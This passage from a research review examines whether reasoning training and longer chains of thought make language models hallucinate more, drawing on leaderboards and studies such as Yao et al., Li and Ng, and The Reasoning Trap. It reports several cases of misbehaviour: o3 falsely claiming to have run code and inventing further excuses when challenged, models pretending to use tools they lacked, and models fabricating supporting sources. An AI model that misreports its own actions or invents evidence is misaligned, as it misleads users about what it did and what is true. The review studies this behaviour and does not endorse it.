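Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, and Carbon had the highest net score. Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. Under the scoring rule of Wei and colleagues, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

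The most recent hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is 51% at maximum effort, which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured in September on the old version of the benchmark. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 92%, and Artificial Analysis noted that accuracy did not fall with the improvement. On 17 November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on version 1.1 of the benchmark.

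Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of questions from the new version. At launch, 86 models scored nearly the same on the public and private questions (a correlation of 0.991), so a later model that does much better on the public ones has probably trained on them.

### The same model with more or less reasoning

The leaderboard lists some models at several effort settings, which change the reasoning budget but not the parameters. "Max" is the highest setting, followed by "xhigh" and "high".

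| Model | Benchmark version | Measure | Higher effort | Lower effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | Accuracy | 57% (xhigh) | 56% (high) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | Accuracy | 67% (max) | 66% (xhigh) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | Accuracy | 68% (max) | 67% (xhigh) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Net score | 43 (xhigh) | 44 (high) |

Higher effort raised accuracy by a point in three of the four comparisons and lowered the net score by a point in the fourth. No single gap is strong evidence of an effect. When Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times each, the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005, which is presumably half a point on the scale of −100 to 100. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of up to about 0.7 points from chance alone, and somewhat more on version 1.1, which has fewer questions.

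Extra reasoning may help little on questions like these. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out the energy content of coal coke if it never learned it. On the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, many of them long tasks in coding and research, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. However, that comparison covers the full range of settings, while all the pairs in the table come from the upper end, so they can't rule out a larger difference between a long chain of thought and none.

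When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, they tested GPT-5 at its "minimal" setting, which is the closest to no reasoning. It was among the ten most accurate models, but they classed it as high in accuracy and low in reliability because it hallucinated so often. GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81%. GPT-5 therefore guessed often whether or not it reasoned at length, so a long chain of thought can't be the only cause.

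This result doesn't rule out that reasoning training makes models more willing to guess. GPT-5 has the same parameters at minimal and high effort, so any effect of reinforcement learning on its willingness to guess would show up at both settings. Testing for that effect would require comparing GPT-5 with the model from before reinforcement learning, which OpenAI has not released.

### Differences between developers

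Hallucination rates vary widely among reasoning models. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were equally accurate (39%), but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave about ten more false answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, without giving more correct ones. In April 2026, the net scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 13 points, while those of GPT-6 Astra's two settings differed by one point.

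The ranking of developers has also changed a lot in a year. At launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that Anthropic had the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku. By April 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 17%, for a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. By November, Google had the two lowest rates, and Claude Fable 5.1 was at about 69%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. OpenAI's rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for Astra.

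Reasoning models have had some of the highest and some of the lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark, and the same developer's models can move from one extreme to the other within a few releases. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate shows that reasoning training doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. More likely, the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model to respond to questions it can't answer. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

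On the final version 1 leaderboard, from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It is a tiny model that does not reason, and it presumably abstained on nearly every question. Argon's rate was 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so its accuracy must have been below 50%. Its low rate also came partly from declining questions, though it's impossible to tell how many of them it could have answered.

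### Invented actions and unfaithful summaries

Two findings from early 2025, neither about factual recall, did much to give reasoning models a reputation for hallucinating. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in the conversations studied. When users challenged it, it tended to defend the claim with further inventions, and in one case said it had used a laptop.

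o3 claimed to have used a tool it didn't have, which is a different failure from misremembering a date that a model may have no way to check. Transluce was looking for such failures in an unreleased model, so its examples show that the behaviour existed but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. OpenAI's later tests of false reports about coding work suggest progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but they don't include o3.

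Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs a leaderboard for document summaries. Each model summarises the same short documents, and an automated detector checks whether the source supports each summary. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates are percentages of all summaries, so they can't be compared with hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which use a different denominator.

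R1's higher hallucination rate on the leaderboard doesn't conflict with its win over V3 on SimpleQA, because the leaderboard tests faithfulness to a source text and SimpleQA tests factuality. The higher rate is good evidence that R1 strayed further from the text, but weaker evidence that it made more false statements. The two models' post-training also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

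According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, reasoning generally reduced hallucinations on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations. Among DeepSeek's later models, however, the reasoning model did no better than the chat model.

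## Does reasoning training itself raise hallucination?

Several research groups have compared openly available reasoning models with the models they were trained from, or with close relatives. Their results conflict, mostly because they tested different training recipes and counted different things as hallucination.

Yu and colleagues have set a standard for such comparisons. Reasoning training would be at fault if one specified change raised a model's reasoning ability and lowered its factual reliability at the same time:

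$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta F$ are the differences in reasoning ability and factual reliability between the changed model and a control. The thresholds $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest differences that matter, which the researchers must fix in advance. Both models must start from the same parameters and otherwise be trained and tested the same way. In 2026 Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard and found none that met it. They say this leaves the question open, since a badly controlled comparison can neither establish harm nor rule it out.

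### Factual recall under three training recipes

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and much easier trivia test. They left out the Wikipedia excerpts that normally come with TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

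| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B (chat) | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
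| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
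| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full recipe gained accuracy on both tests. The three models with only reinforcement learning lost between 6 and 30 points on TriviaQA. Every distilled model lost accuracy when averaged over both tests. The average loss was 3.3 points, or 1.7 without the small Llama model. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe tends to reduce hallucination, while reinforcement learning or distillation alone tends to increase it.

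The models behind this conclusion were compared with different types of counterpart. Among the four models that gained, only GLM-4-Z1-32B has a pretrained base model as its counterpart. R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B are compared with chat models, which have already had post-training. The Qwen3-32B pair is a single model with its thinking mode switched on and off, so training can't explain the gain. *Thinking to Recall* also finds that models can recall more facts when they reason before answering, so the Qwen3 result is probably an effect of thinking at answer time. Yao and colleagues list a pretrained base model as the counterpart for all eight of the other models. The recipe and the type of counterpart therefore change almost together.

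Whether a reasoning model is compared with a pretrained model or a chat model matters because the two types differ in how often they answer. Yao and colleagues put three worked examples before each question to make the pretrained models reply in the right format, and gave the chat and reasoning models the same examples inside the user's message. A pretrained model that follows a pattern of questions and answers will nearly always offer an answer, whereas post-training can teach a model to abstain. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so the comparison favours the pretrained model. The grading instructions had a separate label for questions that a model did not attempt, but Yao and colleagues published only accuracy.

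The GLM-4-Z1-32B pair avoids most of these problems, because a lower rate of abstention can't easily explain a gain over a pretrained model. The gain on SimpleQA is only about 26 questions out of 4,326, which could be chance, but the 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is several times larger than chance would produce. So this model, at least, did not get worse at recalling facts after its full training, though Yao and colleagues did not control that training and can't tell which part helped.

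### Did the models forget?

One explanation for the losses is that training overwrote knowledge. Yao and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each model's parameters had moved from its counterpart's. DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved only about 1/290 as far on average as GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA and GLM-4-Z1-32B gained. The amount of change therefore doesn't predict the loss. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because a small change in certain parameters can do a lot of damage.

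Following individual questions is a better way to look for forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separates the questions a model could answer only before training from those it could answer only afterwards. It compares QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, and several models distilled from R1 with their pretrained base models. Forgetting was low overall, but moderate for knowledge questions and large for questions about culture. The models also made large gains in mathematics and logic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model trained with GRPO, forgot material in many categories. Yao and colleagues also got their worst results from small models.

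Reinforcement learning does not have to damage recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies it to closed-book factual questions, rewarding correct answers and allowing no chain of thought, and reports better recall. The study changes both the subject of the training and the form of the response, so we can't tell from it which change protects a model's knowledge. But it suggests that the recall losses in models like DeepMath-Zero come from something more specific than reinforcement learning itself.

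### Repetition and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers came about. They had Qwen3-32B read wrong responses from one model of each recipe and flag two behaviours. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea without trying another. DeepMath-Zero, asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, repeated one invented quotation over and over until it ran out of room. Their example of think-answer mismatch comes from a distilled model. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band, it settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought and then answered "Fred Hager". (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the bandleader was Jelly Roll Morton.)

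| Share of wrong responses, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Flaw repetition | Think-answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (full recipe) | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen model | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

Most wrong answers show neither behaviour, even in DeepMath-Zero. That model got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and at most 19% of those wrong responses showed either behaviour, or about 12 of every 100 questions. If it would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, the two behaviours would explain about 12 of the 20 points it lost. Their real contribution is probably smaller, because a model is more likely to repeat itself on questions it can't answer.

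The *House of the Dragon* response also never reached a final answer. It lowered the model's accuracy, but a user would have seen no reply, with the false quotation only in the chain of thought. Some of what Yao and colleagues count as increased hallucination in these models is therefore a failure to finish the task. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its TriviaQA score. A problem with producing usable answers seems a more likely cause than losing that much general knowledge from training on mathematics and code, though Yao and colleagues did not check this model for that problem.

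### Consistency and hidden states

Yao and colleagues next tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They asked each model each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as its confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled Qwen 14B model.

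DeepMath-Zero's increase in error is hard to interpret by itself, because its accuracy also fell by 20 points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on TriviaQA, however, rose slightly, so its larger error must come from a change in how consistently it repeats its answers. It had probably become more likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

Yao and colleagues then tried to read uncertainty from the hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on the hidden state at the last word of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. If the probe does well, the model holds information about its chances of being right before it starts to write. They report that probe accuracy rose for models with the full recipe and fell for the rest, from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero.

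These figures can't be right as labelled. Nine of the ten exactly match the models' TriviaQA accuracies in the first table above. A probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero could also score about 85% by always predicting "wrong", so 15.5% would be remarkably bad. The numbers may have been copied from the wrong place, or the probe may have predicted "correct" for every question, which would make its score equal the model's accuracy. Either way, they are no evidence that training removed uncertainty from the hidden states.

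### A comparison with the opposite result

In the same month, Li and Ng (2025) reported in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that reasoning models hallucinate far more. They compared six reasoning models with chat models on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA is a similar Chinese test of 450 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the part of HaluEval they used, a model picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct responses for some of the models.

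| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Hu and colleagues describe the two studies as disagreeing about whether reasoning models hallucinate more even after the full training recipe. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were trained by distillation, without reinforcement learning of their own, and Yao and colleagues also found that distilled models got worse. Li and Ng group the distilled models with the other two because they had learned a similar style of thinking. They attribute the results to outcome rewards,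 but only R1 and QwQ-32B are direct tests of that claim.

R1 beat V3 on both tests in one study and lost to it on all three in the other. The models are the same, so the cause must be in the tests or the way the researchers ran them. Accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA gives credit for correct guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, while TruthfulQA counts a non-committal reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. If R1 guesses more readily than V3, it would gain on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and lose on TruthfulQA, just as o3 gained accuracy on PersonQA while hallucinating more than o1. Neither study reports how often the models abstained, so this explanation remains a guess, and it doesn't account for the HaluEval result, since every question there calls for a choice.

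The HaluEval scores have a different problem. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. To score that low through its choices, it would have to recognise the false answer and choose it almost nine times out of ten. More likely, many of its responses had no final answer in the required form. Li and Ng told models to put the answer between special markers, and some of the R1 errors they examined were responses that were incomplete or didn't match the reference. The chat models also scored below chance in some cases, so the test partly measures whether a model follows the format. R1's own score of 51.8% is suspiciously close to chance for a model that does well at factual recall.

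The same doubt applies to QwQ-32B. It scored 23.2% on TruthfulQA, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the question-by-question study found that QwQ-32B had forgotten only a moderate amount of knowledge. The low score may come from a large rise in false beliefs or from a mismatch between its long responses and the judges.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to mistakes in R1's chain of thought. Because they looked only at questions where R1 did worse, the sample can't show how often a chain of thought corrected an answer that V3 got wrong. In their own results, o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, by between 3 and 8 points. Those two OpenAI models differ in many ways, but they are about as well matched as R1 and V3, and their results point in the opposite direction.

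Yu and colleagues cite tests of long answers in which R1 and QwQ-32B both hallucinated more than the models they were compared with, which also supports Li and Ng on R1. A long answer contains many claims, so a model can state more falsehoods there without being worse at short questions. The evidence suggests that R1 recalls single facts slightly better than V3 but is less reliable in other settings, with no clear sign that outcome rewards are the reason.

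### Inventing tools

The studies so far compare models that other people trained. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did some of the training themselves to study tool hallucination. Models can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing a request in a set format. A model hallucinates a tool when it uses one that doesn't exist or can't help with the task.

SimpleToolHalluBench has 296 questions for each of two tasks. In the no-tool task, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. Asked to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor task, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should admit that the tool is missing. DeepSeek-R1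 judges the responses and also counts a direct answer as a hallucination, since the model could not have known it. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses counted as hallucinations.

Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems that require tools, using ReCall, a method in which the model thinks before each tool call. Tool hallucination rose with the reward, from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool task and from 54.7% to 100% on the distractor task. The model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed (62.4% to 59.8% on one standard test), so general damage doesn't explain the rise. A simpler explanation is that the training problems always came with the tools needed to solve them, so the model earned its reward by calling tools and had no chance to learn that one might be missing.

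In the next experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools, and tool hallucination again rose steadily as accuracy improved. Among the studies here, this is the best evidence of cause, because they began with one model, applied one kind of training and measured the effect at regular intervals. However, they show the rise only as curves, and the experiment covers one 7-billion-parameter model. It also had no control group that learned mathematics without a chain of thought, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. The results also don't show that the model believed more falsehoods. Yu and colleagues classify calls to missing tools as failures of action, separate from errors of fact, which is one reason such results don't answer their question.

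To separate reasoning from reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training with the thinking step removed.

| | No-tool task | Distractor task | Reward on tool problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, is associated with the increase in hallucination. However, the thinking version gained almost four times as much reward in training as the direct version (0.23 against 0.06). If tool hallucination grows as a model gets better at using tools, the thinking version would hallucinate more for that reason alone. On the no-tool task, its hallucination rate rose by about 2.4 points for every 0.01 of reward and the direct version's by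 1.1, so the difference in learning could account for roughly half of the gap. On the distractor task, where the thinking version had already reached 100%, the figures are 2.0 and 1.5. A fairer test would compare the direct version with an earlier snapshot of the thinking version, from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved snapshots every 100 steps.

### Switching thinking on, and larger models

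Yin and colleagues also compared published models. Distillation had a large effect on small models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B invented tools in 74.3% of no-tool questions, against 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The distilled Llama 8B model did so in 96.3%, against 62.5% for its undistilled counterpart. Switching on thinking in a Qwen3 model, which changes no parameters, had a smaller effect.

| Hallucinated responses out of 296 | Thinking off | Thinking on |
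|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no-tool task | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, distractor task | 107 | 168 |
| Qwen3-32B, no-tool task | 15 | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B, distractor task | 138 | 150 |

The difference between modes is clearly larger than chance could produce only for the 8B model on the distractor task. On that task, Yin and colleagues told the thinking models to reason before calling functions and the others only to call functions, so the wording may have contributed. The no-tool task used the same instructions for both modes, and the differences there are small.

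Much larger models show the same pattern. R1 hallucinated tools on 17.6% of no-tool questions and V3 on 10.8%. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, went from 1.0% in its chat version to 4.4% in its thinking version, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 3.7% to 6.1%. The reasoning version did worse in all sixteen comparisons that Yin and colleagues made between published models or modes, which is unlikely to be chance. But the developers of the larger models changed data, rewards and instructions together, so these pairs, like R1 and V3 in the factual tests, can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The rates are also far lower than those of the small Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and the increases of 2 to 7 points on the no-tool task are far smaller than the jump from 35% to 90%. The size of any effect that reasoning training has on this kind of honesty depends heavily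 on the rest of the training recipe.

Yin and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the models' internal activity. After mathematics training, the model's activity on mathematics questions stayed close to the original (a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but on tool questions the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They suggest that training on one subject disturbs how a model handles others. The tool-trained model doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its activity shifted about as much on tool questions as on mathematics questions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a full causal explanation.

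### The cost of repairing it

Instructing the tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given only lowered its no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more probable than the worse one. In pairs where the tool was missing, the better response said so. They also included pairs where the tool was available and the better response used it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

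DPO cut the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the reward on tool problems fell from 0.45 to 0.34. It reversed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination and almost half of the gain in ability. After DPO, the model still solved more tool problems than the starting model (0.34 against 0.22), but it also still invented tools more often.

Yin and colleagues say in their abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Their evidence is one instruction and one DPO run on one small model, and they list supervision of the reasoning steps and new reward designs among the methods they did not try. The low hallucination rates of the larger chat and thinking models also suggest that a model can use tools well and rarely invent them, though they did not measure how well those models use tools.

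## Does thinking longer before answering reduce factual errors?

The last section mostly compared different trained models. Varying only how much a single model writes before it answers isolates the effect of the chain of thought. Turning thinking on often helps a model recall facts, but additional thinking mostly changes how often it attempts an answer.

### From some thinking to more

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models at several thinking lengths on closed-book questions. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly want to know. They also used the 824 questions in FRAMES, which combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most models to answer only when sure and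 otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions under that instruction, so those two got a prompt without it. The study's "hallucination ratio" is the overall error rate.

The way to lengthen thinking depends on the model. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have effort settings, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget. Qwen3 and the distilled R1 models have neither, so the researchers appended the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

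Thinking longer hardly changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest and got about the same number right. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because they often ran out of tokens before finishing at 256. On AA-Omniscience, higher effort settings also changed scores by only a point.

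False answers changed much more. The table gives the models whose overall error rate on SimpleQA clearly rose or fell as thinking grew longer.

| Model | Change in overall error rate (points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

The other seven models showed no consistent improvement.

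### Most of the change is guessing or abstaining

To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues took the questions on which a model gave a false answer at only one of the two thinking lengths, and checked whether its other response was right or an abstention. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the false answers on SimpleQA that disappeared at high effort had become abstentions, and only about 7% had become right answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% had become abstentions. Longer thinking made these two models more cautious but rarely corrected their false answers.

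gpt-oss-20b went the other way. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new false answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. One asked in what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and said it didn't know. At high effort it tried several years, settled on 2005, and then kept producing support for it. It wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, and later that it recalled seeing his name on the society's list for that year. It answered 2005, and the reference answer is 1993. Early in the chain the model had also stated that the fellowships began in 2001, which ruled out the right answer from then on.

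Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that false answers appear earlier at high effort, first occurring 17.2% of the way through the chain, against 45.7% at low effort. This is earlier only relative to the length of the chain. gpt-oss-20b's chains were more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer first appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. The model also wrote far more after reaching it, which is still consistent with justifying a guess it had already made.

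Gemini 2.5 Flash invented evidence more openly. When asked for the amount of a bail bond in 2006, it declined to answer with a thinking budget of 256 tokens. With 512 tokens and no access to search, it wrote that CNN, the *New York Times* and court summaries all confirmed a figure of $2 million. The correct figure was $3,000.

Having a model answer repeatedly and taking the most common response is a safer way to use the same computation. Zhao and colleagues also tested this on five models, with up to 15 answers per question. False answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy rose consistently only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on SimpleQA most of the eliminated false answers became abstentions. A model can convince itself of an answer during one long chain of reasoning, but if its guesses differ across 15 separate chains, no single guess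 gets a majority.

### The limit on what a fixed model can gain

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy should stall. Suppose a question has $m$ possible answers, all equally likely to someone who has not learned the fact, as with a stranger's birthday. Let $I$ be the information about the right answer that the model's parameters hold. Whatever the model writes comes from those parameters, so more text cannot raise $I$. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives a minimum probability of not being right:

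$$\Pr(\text{not right}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and a model that has no information about it, the theorem puts the chance of not answering correctly at about 88% or higher. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Abstentions count as not answering correctly, so the theorem limits accuracy but does not predict whether the model will guess or decline. The overall error rate is the share of questions attempted times the error rate on those attempts. If longer thinking makes a model attempt more questions but the share of all questions it answers correctly stays the same, it must give more false answers.

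The argument doesn't apply when the model can get new information. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy on 200 hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by over 10 percentage points.

The theorem also sets the limit by what the parameters hold, which may be much more than the model can produce when it answers immediately. If so, thinking could help it produce some of the rest.

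### Some thinking against none

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking off and with thinking on at a low setting. For GPT-5, they used the "minimal" setting instead of turning thinking off. The table shows percentages of SimpleQA questions, and the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate on attempts |
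|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92% → 91% |

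Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in false answers because it answered far fewer questions, and it also got slightly fewer right. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted far more questions, so it nearly doubled its right answers but also gave 19 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Only the two OpenAI models became much more likely to be right when they answered.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of why the two comparisons can seem to conflict. Raising its reasoning effort from minimal to low doubled its accuracy and cut false answers by about ten per 100 questions. Raising it from low to high added about nine false answers per 100 questions, with little or no gain in accuracy.

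Averages like these combine gains and losses on individual questions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to each TriviaQA question with and without thinking in five sizes of Qwen3. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B corrected 11.74% of the questions but got 7.50% wrong that it had answered correctly without thinking. The other sizes were similar, with 10 to 12% corrected and 5 to 7% newly wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the net gain was 4 points, the same as Yao and colleagues found, but about 16% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

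Wang and colleagues use "thinking-induced hallucination" for cases where a model answers a question correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, since an unsure model can give different answers to the same question in the same mode. The right baseline would be how often answers go from correct to incorrect between two runs without thinking. Wang and colleagues also found that the reasoning behind these incorrect answers often contains phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Reasoning models use such phrases a lot, so the finding would be more informative with a count of them in reasoning that corrected an answer.

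The average gain can also be very small. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether models abstain from questions they can't answer, turning on thinking raised the accuracy of 13 models by an average of 1.1 points when they had no documents to consult.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

Thinking helps with the Pink Floyd question because the model first needs the year Picasso died, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question that needs only one fact and no working out. *Thinking to Recall* studies this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates.

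The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Thinking raised this chance for every model on both sets, sometimes nearly doubling it. Questions labelled as multi-step gained no more than simple ones. The measure shows whether a model can produce a right answer in several tries, which is different from what it will tell a user who asks once, and it doesn't penalize wrong answers. A model that merely varied its guesses more would also score higher.

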